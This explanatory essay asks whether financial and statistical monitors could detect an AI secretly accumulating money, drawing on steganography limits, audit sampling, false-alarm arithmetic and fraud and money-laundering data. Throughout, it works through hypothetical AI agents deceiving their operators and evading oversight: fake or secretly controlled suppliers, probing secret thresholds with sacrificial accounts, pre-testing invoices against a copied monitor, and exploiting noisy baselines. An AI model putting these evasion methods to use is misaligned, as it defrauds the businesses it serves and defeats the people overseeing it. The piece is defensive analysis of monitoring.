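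Suppose a bank reviews any weekly total above $10,000. An agent that knows this can take $9,900 a week indefinitely without being reviewed. If the bank instead draws a secret threshold between $2,000 and $10,000 each week, an agent taking $9,900 has a 99% chance of being reviewed in the first week. Even at $2,080 a week, where the weekly risk is only 1%, it has about a 41% chance of being reviewed within a year. To avoid any risk of review, it has to stay at $2,000 a week, about a fifth of what it could take before.

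Keeping the rule secret means the bank reviews many more honest customers, because they can't adjust to a rule they don't know. An AI with hundreds of accounts could also sacrifice some of them to find the thresholds. Secrecy would be even harder to keep if the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, because an agent could use its own judgments of what looks suspicious to predict the monitor's.

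The proposal's biggest limitation for detecting covert accumulation is that it covers only agents inside the market. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might be registered, but its copies on rented chips could pose as human freelancers and never enter the market. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture a central monitoring system and switch off its safeguards or use them as weapons. Many of the measures still need development, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

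### AI pointed at the wrong records

Even if legitimate actors have 220 times as much AI as the hidden actor, they may not be using it where the evidence is. The best evidence against the fake supplier is in the manufacturer's purchasing system. The cloud provider can't read that system, however much it spends on monitoring, and the manufacturer has no monitor.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. An attacker who spends something has an advantage over a defender who spends nothing. Maschmeyer expects small and medium-sized businesses to be the most attractive targets, since they already struggle with ordinary threats. Average investment across the economy could move well past the turning point while thousands of mid-sized manufacturers stayed at the beginning of the curve.

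In the thread on Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, asks why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, there is no AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody built one beforehand. One missing product doesn't prove much. Banks have been building fraud detection for decades, but they do it because fraud costs them money, so this is a poor guide to what they would build against an AI that costs them nothing.

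Defenders with access to AI can't always use it for their work. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the work, according to Maschmeyer. The company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

Better monitors can also help those they are meant to catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offence as well and shift the balance "in sometimes unpredictable ways". Its example is software that finds security flaws, which attackers can use too. A fraud detector can be misused in the same way. If the manufacturer's agent can get a copy of the bank's model, or a similar one, it can test each invoice first and submit only those that pass.

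The bank can at least keep its own model private and retrain it. It is less clear who would pay to search for an AI that supports itself through honest freelance work, since nobody it deals with has a commercial reason to look.

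## How much can be hidden as total volume grows

Even if somebody pays for the search and the monitor can read every record, an AI could still take small amounts without standing out. How much could it take this way, and does that amount grow as the legitimate economy grows?

Statisticians and engineers have answered closely related questions about computer logs, digital photographs and radio signals. None of that work is about AI agents, so applying it to an AI economy is an inference, and any resulting dollar figures are illustrations.

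### False alarms

If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both ill and healthy people, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among 10,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 100 who are healthy. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is and expecting the chance to be near 99%.

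*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even if the software catches every attempt, its false-alarm rate must be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine.

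Axelsson assumed that a security officer would put up with alerts that were wrong half the time. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggest that even this is optimistic, and that most people would have stopped trusting the alarm by then. (Burglars seem to have known this for a long time. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to attack an electronic alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false ones.)

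Payment systems are much bigger. One might process a billion transactions a day, somewhat more than Visa handles, with 1,000 illicit transactions among them. Its monitor catches 90% of the illicit transactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| Transactions a day | Illicit | False-alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 900 |
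| 10 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 million | 900 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 million | 900 |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 million | 9,000 |

In the first row, about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. If legitimate volume grows tenfold, the false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold to keep the queue the same length. If illicit activity also grows tenfold and the monitor's error rates don't change, the share of genuine alerts stays the same, but there are ten times as many alerts to investigate.

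Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records and break-ins probably wouldn't increase as fast. It would also get worse if a single AI took a steady amount from a growing economy.

A tenfold cut in false alarms may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the monitor gives every transaction a suspicion score, and the scores of honest and illicit transactions follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the alert threshold until the false-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the share of illicit transactions caught from 90% to 74%. Another tenfold cut lowers it to 54%. Volume could therefore grow a hundredfold without producing more false alarms, and the monitor would still catch more than half of illicit transactions. But real customers sometimes make unusual payments, such as buying a boat or paying a whole year's business insurance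 at once, so more honest transactions may have extreme scores than a bell curve predicts. The more common these are, the more illicit transactions the monitor has to miss to achieve the same cut in false alarms.

A second AI monitor could also screen the alerts before they reach investigators. If it dismissed 99.9% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the true ones, investigators would receive about 1,000 false alerts and 810 true ones a day. About 55% of the alerts would then be false, close to the half that Axelsson thought tolerable. But the first monitor has already flagged the honest transactions it reviews as suspicious, so to distinguish them from dishonest ones, the second monitor would need evidence that the first didn't have.

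Judging suppliers rather than invoices also helps. The manufacturer's purchasing agent submits one fake invoice a week. A monitor that scored each supplier once a year would have a year's evidence for each decision and 52 times fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but it could detect the fraud a year late.

### Random audits

An auditor doesn't need to know what looks suspicious. The auditor can pick transactions at random and investigate each one properly. If a share f of all transactions is illicit and the auditor checks m of them, then:

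- chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^m

For a 95% chance of finding at least one illicit transaction, the number of random checks, m, has to be about 3 ÷ f, where f is the fraction of transactions that are illicit. That means about 300 checks if 1% of transactions are illicit, and about 3 million if one in a million is.

The number of random checks needed to detect a hidden activity that makes up a given share of transactions doesn't depend on total volume. If the activity makes up 1% of transactions, 300 checks will probably find it whether the market has 100,000 transactions or 100 billion, for the same reason that a pollster needs no larger sample for a big country than for a small one.

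If the number of illicit transactions stays fixed as total volume grows, the number of checks an auditor needs grows in proportion to volume. To find one of 1,000 illicit transactions, the auditor needs about 3 million checks among a billion transactions and about 30 million among 10 billion, which is 0.3% of transactions in both cases.

Whether checking 0.3% is affordable depends on who does it. If each check takes a person half an hour, 3 million checks a day would require nearly 190,000 people working eight-hour days. If an AI could do the same check for ten cents, they would cost $300,000 a day. The result of the model by Catalini and colleagues also depends on whether checking has to use human time.

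An AI can make theft harder for an auditor to find by using fewer, larger transactions. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the purchasing agent's 52 yearly invoices, an auditor would have to check nearly 6% of all the manufacturer's invoices. If the agent took everything in one payment, the auditor would have to check 95% of them. Auditors can counter this by sampling dollars instead of transactions, so that a $1 million payment is a thousand times more likely to be picked than a $1,000 one. The sample size needed then depends only on the share of the money stolen, however the AI divides it up.

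Random audits have no baseline to go out of date, and an AI can't learn to avoid them as long as the choice is truly random. The weak point is the check itself. An auditor who recognises only half of the illicit transactions examined needs twice as many checks. No number of checks will expose an AI that earns its money from honest work. (Inspectors who sample chips or computing jobs can use the same formula, with the same weakness.)

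### The square-root law

Steganography is hiding a message inside something innocent. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) reports that in 2018 a General Electric employee emailed himself a picture of a sunset with 40 Excel and MATLAB files hidden in it. A larger picture can hide a larger message, but not in proportion to its size. A picture with 100 times as many pixels can safely hide only about ten times as much.

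*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves that a hidden message can grow only with the square root of the number of pixels, for a very simple kind of picture in which each pixel is like a coin toss. Hiding a message changes the odds for the pixels it uses, and a detector looks for the change by counting heads. A million fair coins give about 500,000 heads, with a typical variation of 500 either way. With 100 times as many coins, the typical variation is only 10 times as large, at 5,000. The message has to stay small enough for its effect on the count to pass for this variation.

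Radio has a similar limit. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who tries to reach a receiver unnoticed by hiding a weak signal in the random noise that a listening warden's equipment picks up. If the length of the message grows no faster than the square root of the transmission time, the sender can keep the warden's chance of detecting it close to that of guessing, whatever statistical test the warden uses. If it grows faster, then over a long enough transmission either the warden almost certainly detects it or the receiver can't read it reliably.

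The law also holds up fairly well in practice. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and colleagues tested four detection methods on real images and found that the results closely matched the law. Vlasov repeated the test with newer hiding and detection methods on two sets of photographs, each containing nearly 10,000 or more, and the law still appeared to hold.

In the next example, bank accounts replace the pixels. Each account holds $10,000 on average, with independent random variation ("noise") of about $1,000. A monitor has the exact values of both figures and raises an alert if the total is more than three standard deviations above its expected value. If nothing is wrong, it raises an alert about once in 740 checks.

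| Accounts | Total money | Hideable amount, exact baseline | Hideable amount, baseline uncertain by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 billion | $3 million (0.03%) | $100 million (1%) |
| 100 million | $1 trillion | $30 million (0.003%) | $10 billion (1%) |

When the baseline is exact, an AI can hide ten times as much money among 100 times as many accounts, but the hidden share falls to a tenth of what it was. Supporters of the needle-in-a-haystack argument can cite the larger amount, and opponents can cite the smaller share.

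To get this result, the AI would have to spread the hidden total across many accounts, at $3 an account in the first row and 30 cents in the second. It would also need access to all those accounts. The manufacturer's agent can hide only among the manufacturer's own invoices, so growth in AI commerce elsewhere helps it little.

Better monitors reduce the noise that a sender can hide in. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) give the warden every advantage they can, including timing, calibration data and the details of how everyone transmits. The warden subtracts the best possible estimate of all the legitimate signals and tests what remains. The square-root law still holds, but how much the sender can hide now depends on the noise left after the subtraction.

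In the accounts example, a monitor that predicted each balance from the customer's history might reduce the unexplained noise per account from $1,000 to $100. The amount that could be hidden among 100 million accounts would then fall from $30 million back to $3 million. To keep that amount constant as volume grows, the noise per account would have to fall tenfold for every hundredfold rise in volume.

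Ahmadi and colleagues also find that the sender does best by putting most of the signal where the warden's predictions are worst. A channel with twice the variance left over after prediction gets four times the covert power. An AI using this strategy would probably choose the newest kinds of commerce, where monitors have the least history to learn from.

### When the baseline is uncertain

In the last column of the table, by contrast, the hideable amount grows in proportion to volume, so the hidden share stays at 1%. A monitor that can't determine whether the average account should hold $9,900 or $10,100 can't treat an extra $100 per account as suspicious. Looking at more accounts doesn't help, because the same error applies to all of them.

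Even a 1% uncertainty in the baseline matters more than random noise once there are more than 900 accounts. At 100 million accounts, the square-root figure applies only if the monitor's estimate of the true average is accurate to within 30 cents.

*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that a radio sender can beat the square-root law when the background noise fluctuates, even within known limits, because the monitor has no constant baseline for comparison. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) describes a "wall", a signal strength below which a detector with a slightly wrong model of the noise becomes unreliable no matter how long it listens. More data and computing power won't let a monitor reliably detect signals below that level without a better model of what is normal.

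He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, think that earlier work exaggerated how much a sender can hide this way, because it assumed that the noise was at the worst level for the warden. A sender can't count on that, so they average over all the levels the noise could take.

Their approach gives smaller figures than those in the table. Suppose the true average is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% below to 1% above $10,000, and the AI must keep the sum of the monitor's chances of a false alarm and of a miss at 95% or more, where 100% is no better than guessing. The AI can then take only about $1 billion from the 100 million accounts, or $10 million from the 1 million, a tenth of the amounts in the table. But these amounts still grow in proportion to volume, and $1 billion is more than 30 times what the AI could hide from a monitor with an exact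 baseline.

In some models, monitoring can still work with an imperfect baseline. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) derives a parallel to the square-root law for a detector whose knowledge of normal files is also incomplete. The problem in the accounts example is an error that stays the same size however much data the monitor collects.

AI commerce seems likely to produce errors of that kind because its patterns change so fast. For example, nobody could have predicted to within 1% how soon new crypto wallets would start making x402 payments.

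An AI could also make the baseline noisier on purpose. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists a "friendly jammer", an accomplice who adds random noise, as one way for a sender to hide more than the square-root law allows. Bash and colleagues imagine networks of cheap, disposable jammers. In a payment system, accounts that traded with one another at random could have the same effect, much as wash trades already inflate the x402 counts.

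The square-root law also fails if the AI can imitate normal activity perfectly. Ker explains that someone who knows exactly how ordinary pictures vary can make altered ones that match them in every statistical respect, and can then hide an amount proportional to the total size. Ker doubts that anyone knows this about real pictures. But growing volume also gives an imitator more examples to learn from. Bash and colleagues describe work in which a growing supply of ordinary files let the hider build a model good enough to hide more than the law allows.

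The trick works only when the hider can replace part of the normal activity rather than just add to it. A fake invoice adds to what the manufacturer spends. Suppose the agent instead sends a genuine order for bolts to a company it secretly controls, which buys the bolts wholesale and delivers them at the usual price. The manufacturer's spending doesn't change, so a monitor that looked for unusual totals would find nothing, and the agent keeps the supplier's profit.

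### Weak signals in large numbers

So far the monitor has looked only at the total. It can do better by counting the accounts that are a little too high.

Suppose an AI uses 500 of the million accounts and adds $2,500 to each. The total rises by $1.25 million, well below the $3 million that would trigger an alert. No single account stands out either, because many honest customers have an extra $2,500. But by chance, about 233 honest accounts should be above $13,500, with a typical variation of 15. The AI's accounts add about 79 more, roughly five times that variation, so the monitor can be confident that something is wrong. However, only one in four of the accounts above $13,500 belongs to the AI, and most of the AI's accounts are below that amount.

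Donoho and Jin developed a general version of this test in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. Higher criticism compares the number of results above many different thresholds with the number expected by chance, and takes the biggest discrepancy. It can be used without knowing how many illicit accounts there are or how far they stand out.

There is a sharp limit to what any test of this kind can do. In the mathematical model, n is the number of accounts and n^(1−β) of them are illicit, so a higher β means that they are rarer. Each illicit account is too high by √(2r × ln n) standard deviations, so a higher r means a stronger signal. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives the detection boundary, which Ingster and Jin found independently:

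- if r is at most ¼, detection is possible when β is below ½ + r
- if r is between ¼ and 1, detection is possible when β is below 1 − (1 − √r)²

For 500 illicit accounts in a million, β is about 0.55. The boundary is then at r = 0.05, or about 1.2 standard deviations per account. To pick out most of the illicit accounts without also picking out many honest ones, r has to exceed β, which takes about 3.9 standard deviations. Between 1.2 and 3.9, the monitor can tell that illicit accounts exist but can't say which most of them are. (The theorem describes what happens as n becomes extremely large. With only a million accounts, the signals have to be somewhat stronger than 1.2.)

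If the economy grows to 100 million accounts and the AI still uses 500, the test fails to detect it. About 23,300 honest accounts are above $13,500, and that count typically varies by about 150, so the 79 that the AI adds make no visible difference. If the AI had grown with the economy and used 50,000 accounts, it would add about 7,900 to the count, which the test would easily detect.

The test depends heavily on knowing how much honest accounts vary. If the true variation were $1,023 instead of $1,000, honest customers alone would produce the same excess as the AI's 500 accounts. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that later work found the spread of the illicit accounts also has a surprisingly large effect on what a test can detect.

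After a successful test, investigators would know that several hundred accounts were probably illicit, but a bank can't freeze 312 customers' accounts when about 233 of those customers have done nothing wrong. It could investigate all 312, which is a much better use of time than choosing accounts at random.

### Linked accounts and separate monitors

The square-root figures assume that accounts vary independently, but real accounts tend to move together because wages arrive on the same days and a recession affects nearly everyone. If the correlation between any two of the 100 million accounts were just one in 10,000, the amount that could be hidden would rise from $30 million to about $3 billion, and it would grow in proportion to volume, as it does with an uncertain baseline.

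Some kinds of dependence don't cause this harm. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the law to files in which each element depends on the one before it, as neighbouring pixels do, and the influence of one element on another fades with distance. The harm comes from a shock that hits every account at once. A monitor can subtract the shock if it can measure it separately. Paydays are known in advance, but a sudden change in how AI agents spend might be hard to distinguish from the activity the monitor is trying to detect.

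The calculations also assume that one monitor sees every account, but in reality each bank watches only its own customers. Suppose 100 banks have a million accounts each and share no information. If together they keep the same overall rate of false alarms as a single monitor, an AI that spread its takings evenly across all the banks would have an even chance of hiding about $170 million, compared with $30 million under the single monitor. The banks could bring this down to $30 million by pooling their totals, without sharing any customer's details, provided that somebody was responsible for adding the totals up.

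A monitor can avoid the statistical limits by matching records against one another, which requires no estimate of what is normal. If every invoice must correspond to a delivery that someone at the factory signed for, a fake supplier fails the check no matter how many honest suppliers there are. An accomplice who delivers real bolts would pass, and catching that arrangement requires finding out who owns the supplier.

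### An amount or a share

With a good baseline, growth in total volume tends to make it easier for an AI to hide a fixed amount of money and harder to hide a fixed share of the total. So whether growth makes the world safer depends partly on what an AI would need the money for.

At $2 an hour, the $30 million the AI could hide among 100 million accounts would rent about 1,700 AI chips for a year. Before the economy grew, the AI could hide only $3 million, enough to rent about 170. If chip time also became ten times cheaper as the economy grew, the $30 million would rent about 17,000 chips, giving the AI 100 times the computing power it had before. But everyone else would have 100 times as much money and pay the same lower price, so the AI's share of computing power would fall to a tenth of what it was.

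How dangerous this growth is depends on whether an AI needs an absolute amount or a share of the economy to reach its goal. The growth would weaken an AI that had to compete with the leading AI companies, but it would bring an AI planning a single cyberattack much closer to its goal, unless the defences against that attack also improved.

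## Payments: how well detection has kept up with transaction volume

Banks have spent decades looking for small amounts of illicit money in a growing volume of legitimate payments, so payments are the longest-running test of whether monitoring keeps up. Card fraud has mostly fallen as a share of spending, but the authorities still recover only a percent or two of what criminals earn. Banks use much the same software against card fraud and money laundering. One big difference is that they get complaints from the victims of card fraud but not from a money launderer's clients.

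### From a payment to a report

A bank has a fraction of a second to accept or decline a card payment. In that time, its software turns the payment into a list of features, such as the amount, the hour, the country, the device and whether the customer has paid this payee before. A model then combines the features into a risk score. XGBoost, a widely used kind of model, adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the trees before it. A tree might check whether the payee is less than three months old and then whether the amount is larger than usual. The software chooses these tests itself, by finding the ones that best separated fraudulent payments from legitimate ones in the past, so somebody must first have labelled those payments.

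Other software looks for patterns across accounts. If 20 people each send $900 to an account that opened last week, and the account sends $18,000 abroad within the hour, each of the 20 payments looks ordinary, but the whole pattern looks like a "gather-scatter" scheme for moving criminal money.

If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert. The bank may decline a flagged card payment or ask the customer to confirm it. Suspected laundering takes longer. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, the bank will typically refer the case to an internal investigation team or ask the customer for more information. If the team confirms the suspicion, the bank may report it to the national financial intelligence unit, a government agency that collects such reports for investigators.

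The manufacturer's purchasing agent would probably get a low risk score. It pays a few hundred dollars during office hours, from the company's usual system and with valid credentials. The only unusual feature is that the supplier is new, and after a few months the supplier will have a payment history.

### Card fraud

The longest detailed record is in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. Fraud losses on UK cards fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Total losses fell only slightly, from £618 million to £595 million. Together, these figures imply that spending grew by about 40%.

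The European Central Bank (ECB) recorded a fall in fraud on cards issued in Europe's single payments area, from 4.8 cents per €100 in 2008 to 2.8 cents in 2021. The worldwide rate fell more slowly, from 6.61 cents per $100 in 2021 to 6.43 cents in 2024, according to the Nilson Report, a trade publication on the card industry (*Issue 1276*, 2024; *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion*, 2026). In Australia, AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024* shows a 12% rise in fraud in a single year.

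| Cards | Source | Earlier rate per 100 spent | Later rate per 100 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's single payments area | ECB | 4.8 cents (2008) | 2.8 cents (2021) |
| UK | UK Finance | 8.4p (2016) | 5.7p (2025) |
| Worldwide | Nilson Report | 6.61 cents (2021) | 6.43 cents (2024) |
| Australia | AusPayNet | 7.02 cents (2023) | 7.88 cents (2024) |

The Australian increase came from online and telephone purchases abroad, where the fraud rate was about 15 times the overall rate. Europe has a similar problem. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts the fraud rate on card payments to sellers outside the European Economic Area at about 17 times the domestic rate. Sellers there may not have to apply "strong customer authentication", which makes the payer confirm a purchase in a second way, such as with a code sent to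 a phone.

The same report describes the fraud rate across all types of payment as stable, at about 0.002% of value from 2022 to 2024. But the value of fraud rose 17% in 2024, to €4.2 billion, and a rate rounded to one significant figure may not show a change of that size. For example, a rise from 0.0017% to 0.0020% would appear as 0.002% in both years.

Better detection may explain only part of the fall in card fraud. David Robertson, publisher of Nilson Report, says AI tools have given the industry its best fraud models ever, and that criminals are "no longer outpacing the good guys". But judging by Nilson's own figures, other defences seem to matter a great deal too. In 2023, fraud losses were 11.01 cents per $100 on cards issued in the US and 5.08 cents on cards issued elsewhere. Access to AI is unlikely to explain the gap, since American banks can buy the same tools as anyone else. According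 to Nilson Report, the US lacks widespread use of PINs in shops and any rule that makes merchants adopt stronger checks online. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* also links a 12% fall in online and telephone card fraud to strong authentication. These measures work mainly by making payments harder to exploit, not by catching criminals.

The British figures give detection a better claim. In 2016, banks stopped about 61% of attempted card fraud by value, and in 2025 they stopped about 69%. (Some of the payments that banks block and count as fraud may have been honest ones, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

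Criminals have adapted by stealing less at a time. The number of UK card-fraud cases more than doubled, from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, while the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. A bank that judged itself by money lost would think it was keeping up, even if its staff had to deal with twice as many cases.

Some criminals have also moved to authorised push payment fraud, which card statistics don't include. They trick people into sending the money themselves. UK losses from this fraud rose from £421 million in 2020 to £576 million in 2025. But this hasn't cancelled out the progress on other kinds of fraud, since combined losses rose by only 6% over those five years.

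### What a complaint is worth

Cardholders have good reason to report charges they don't recognise, because UK banks refund almost all such cases. The bank also learns from the report that its model scored a fraudulent payment as legitimate. It can add the payment to its training data with the correct label, often within weeks, and the next version of the model has a better chance of catching similar payments.

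Complaints also let banks count the fraud they miss. UK Finance can say that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025 because customers reported most of the other 30p. These reports give a decent indication of whether the important cases of card fraud trigger alerts.

Suppose 100 of a bank's accounts are used to launder money and its monitor finds ten of them. Nobody reports the other 90, so the bank's records list them as legitimate. The next model then trains on ten correct labels and 90 wrong ones. It may become very good at finding accounts like the ten, and less likely to flag accounts like the 90. The bank would still measure a high detection rate, because the model would catch nearly every case the bank knew about.

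Reporting a theft promptly also helps to get money back. In the fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $363 million of thefts to a rapid-response programme run by FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency's partners froze half of the money, a very large share by the standards of money laundering, and about a quarter of the total went back to victims. The programme handled only 392 referrals, with an average loss of about $925,000, so these thefts were unusually large.

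Complaints help detection much less when they come late. People who lose money to investment or romance scams sometimes take years to realise it, and UK Finance counts the loss only once somebody has confirmed the fraud. Many of the cases in its 2025 figures probably began well before 2025, so a model trained on them would be learning from old scams.

### Money laundering

US financial institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, doesn't give the share that anyone acted on. It reports that 11.7% of the investigations that the US tax agency's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other institution, mostly a suspicious activity report, but that in 88.6% of the cases the division opened, at least one filing already existed on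 the main suspect.

The gap between those two percentages suggests that the reports are more useful for investigating existing suspects than for identifying new ones. Investigators who already suspect someone usually find something when they search the reports. If they suspected the purchasing agent's fake supplier, they might find a bank's report on it from months earlier, but that report probably wouldn't have made them suspect it.

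Taxlive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework* summarises a 2017 study by Europol, the EU's police agency, which found that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports further. That share had hardly changed since 2006, even though the number of reports kept rising. Investigations must therefore have kept pace in the narrow sense that their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of reports, but they covered only a small share of reports throughout.

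Filing more suspicious transaction reports doesn't seem to have led to many more money laundering convictions. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared reports filed in EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions up to 2016. The countries averaged about 231 reports and one conviction a year for every 100,000 people. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but each additional report was associated with a smaller increase in convictions than the one before.

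Even that relationship may not be causal, because reports and convictions both tended to rise over the period, and any two rising quantities will look related. Once Jensen and colleagues controlled for the shared trend and for fixed differences between countries, they found no statistically significant effect of reports on convictions. The data are a decade old, and laundering convictions are a narrow measure, since a report might help convict someone of tax evasion or drug dealing instead. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the number of reports as a measure of success.

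Banks have a reason to report customers they don't really suspect, because a regulator can fine them for failing to report a crime but is much less likely to punish them for reporting an honest customer. In an economic model by Előd Takáts, which Jensen and colleagues describe, large fines lead banks to "cry wolf", sending so many weak reports that the authorities can't find the strong ones. Bank staff told Jensen and colleagues that they call these "defensive reports". Fewer reports may also lead to more convictions. Jensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which reports rose and convictions fell in the US, while reports fell and convictions rose in the Netherlands.

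Authorities are no better at recovering the money. EU authorities seized about €2.4 billion of criminal assets a year in the early 2010s and €4.1 billion a year in 2020 and 2021, according to *Money laundering criminals are adapting to new technology* by the ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. Europol's director estimated that the later amount was still less than 2% of what criminal organisations earn. In the 2017 Europol study, the confiscated share was barely 1%. Recovery is also weak outside Europe. The FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, rates more than 80% of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness at recovering assets.

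Nobody can measure criminal earnings directly, so a change in the estimate from 1% to 2% could be an improvement or just a different guess. There is no clear sign that detection got worse as payments grew, so volume alone doesn't seem to have overwhelmed it. But detection was poor throughout, despite several decades of better computers.

### Which record fits an accumulating AI

An AI that used stolen card details to buy things would face the most effective detection system, because cardholders would complain about the charges. An AI trying to stay hidden would probably choose victims who were less likely to notice.

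Banks have recently done well against invoice fraud, in which a criminal persuades a company to send money owed to a genuine supplier to the wrong account. UK losses from invoice and similar payment-instruction scams were £41 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020. One defence is "confirmation of payee", which checks that the name on a payment matches the name on the account. If an AI purchasing agent chose a fake supplier, the payment would pass this check, because the account would belong to the company named on the invoice.

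The agent's scheme is closer to what UK Finance calls "malicious payee" fraud, in which the payer sends money to the intended payee, who is a fraudster. Losses from this type of fraud rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. UK Finance explains that people who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings, and that these scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. Warnings would be even less useful in the agent's case, because the agent receiving them is the one committing the fraud.

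The manufacturer might still find the fraud at its annual audit and complain, but an AI that earned its money through honest freelance work would give no one a reason to complain. It wouldn't be laundering money in the usual sense, because it would have no proceeds of crime to disguise. Terrorist financing is a closer comparison, because that money can also come from honest work and be criminal only in its purpose.

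An AI secretly accumulating money it earned lawfully would resemble a money launderer and probably be harder to detect. Laundering begins with a crime, which somebody may report and investigators can work forward from. If the AI earned its money honestly, the bank would have to notice something about the account itself. The AI might have opened it with a false identity or through a human front, which would give investigators something to find. Its spending might also look strange for a person, with no rent or groceries and almost everything going on rented chips. This clue would weaken as legitimate self-funding agents became common.

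A bank that wanted to train a model to detect accounts secretly controlled by AIs would also have few confirmed examples to train it on. Bollinger and colleagues lacked such examples too. The bank would have to look for unfamiliar behaviour without knowing what it looked like.

### What Project Hertha found

Project Hertha, run by the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested a question closely related to how well detection keeps up with transaction volume. It also tested whether banks catch more financial crime when someone can see payments between all of them. No suitable real data existed, so the project used AI models trained on anonymised bank data to generate a year of artificial payments, with 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. It then adjusted the results to match British statistics.

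The project then added 2,000 simulated laundering schemes of ten types, involving 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions. Detection models trained on seven types using data from the first nine months, then had to find illicit accounts in the last three months. They got no labelled examples of the other three types, which represented unfamiliar behaviour. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

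| Who was looking | Familiar schemes found | Unfamiliar schemes found | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

The percentages are shares of illicit accounts. The project's headline figures, 12% more accounts found overall and 26% more for unfamiliar schemes, are relative improvements on the banks' own results. Out of 100 illicit accounts, the banks found 44 alone and 49 with help. The models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, so about half the flagged accounts were legitimate even in the best case.

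The pooled view helps because criminals spread their activity out. If the 20 payments in the gather-scatter example came from accounts at eight banks, each sending bank would see only two or three customers paying $900 to somebody elsewhere, while the payment system would have records of all 20. Its data included only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a pseudonym for each account, but adding its scores doubled the accuracy of detection for some complex schemes. The scores were much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts or mixed cash with electronic payments.

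The payment system's scores also worked best as an additional input to the banks' own models, which could learn when to rely on them. Banks that simply trusted the scores would have done worse than banks that ignored them.

So pooling would do little to detect covert accumulation by the purchasing agent, which uses one supplier with one account. It could help more with hundreds of copies that held accounts at different banks and kept sending money to one another.

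The most worrying result came from the BIS Innovation Hub's tests of "unsupervised" models, which look for anomalies without labelled examples of past crime. These models found just 5% of the accounts in unfamiliar schemes, compared with 31% for models trained on other schemes. The unsupervised models did five times better than picking accounts at random, but 95% of the accounts they flagged were legitimate, because unusual behaviour is usually innocent.

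A deep learning model built on the same general design as chatbots detected unfamiliar schemes better than XGBoost did. The measure was average precision, a score out of 1 that is higher when a model finds more illicit accounts and flags fewer honest ones. When banks and the payment system worked together, XGBoost scored 0.15 on unfamiliar schemes and the newer model scored 0.24. On familiar schemes they scored almost the same, 0.55 and 0.56. This gives some support to the view that monitors will improve as AI does, in the area where they most need to improve.

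### What artificial payments leave out

Every illicit account in Hertha's training schemes had a correct label because the project had created the crimes, whereas a real bank has labels only for the criminals it caught. The experiment therefore did not include the problem of the 90 missed accounts, and a bank with real data would probably do worse.

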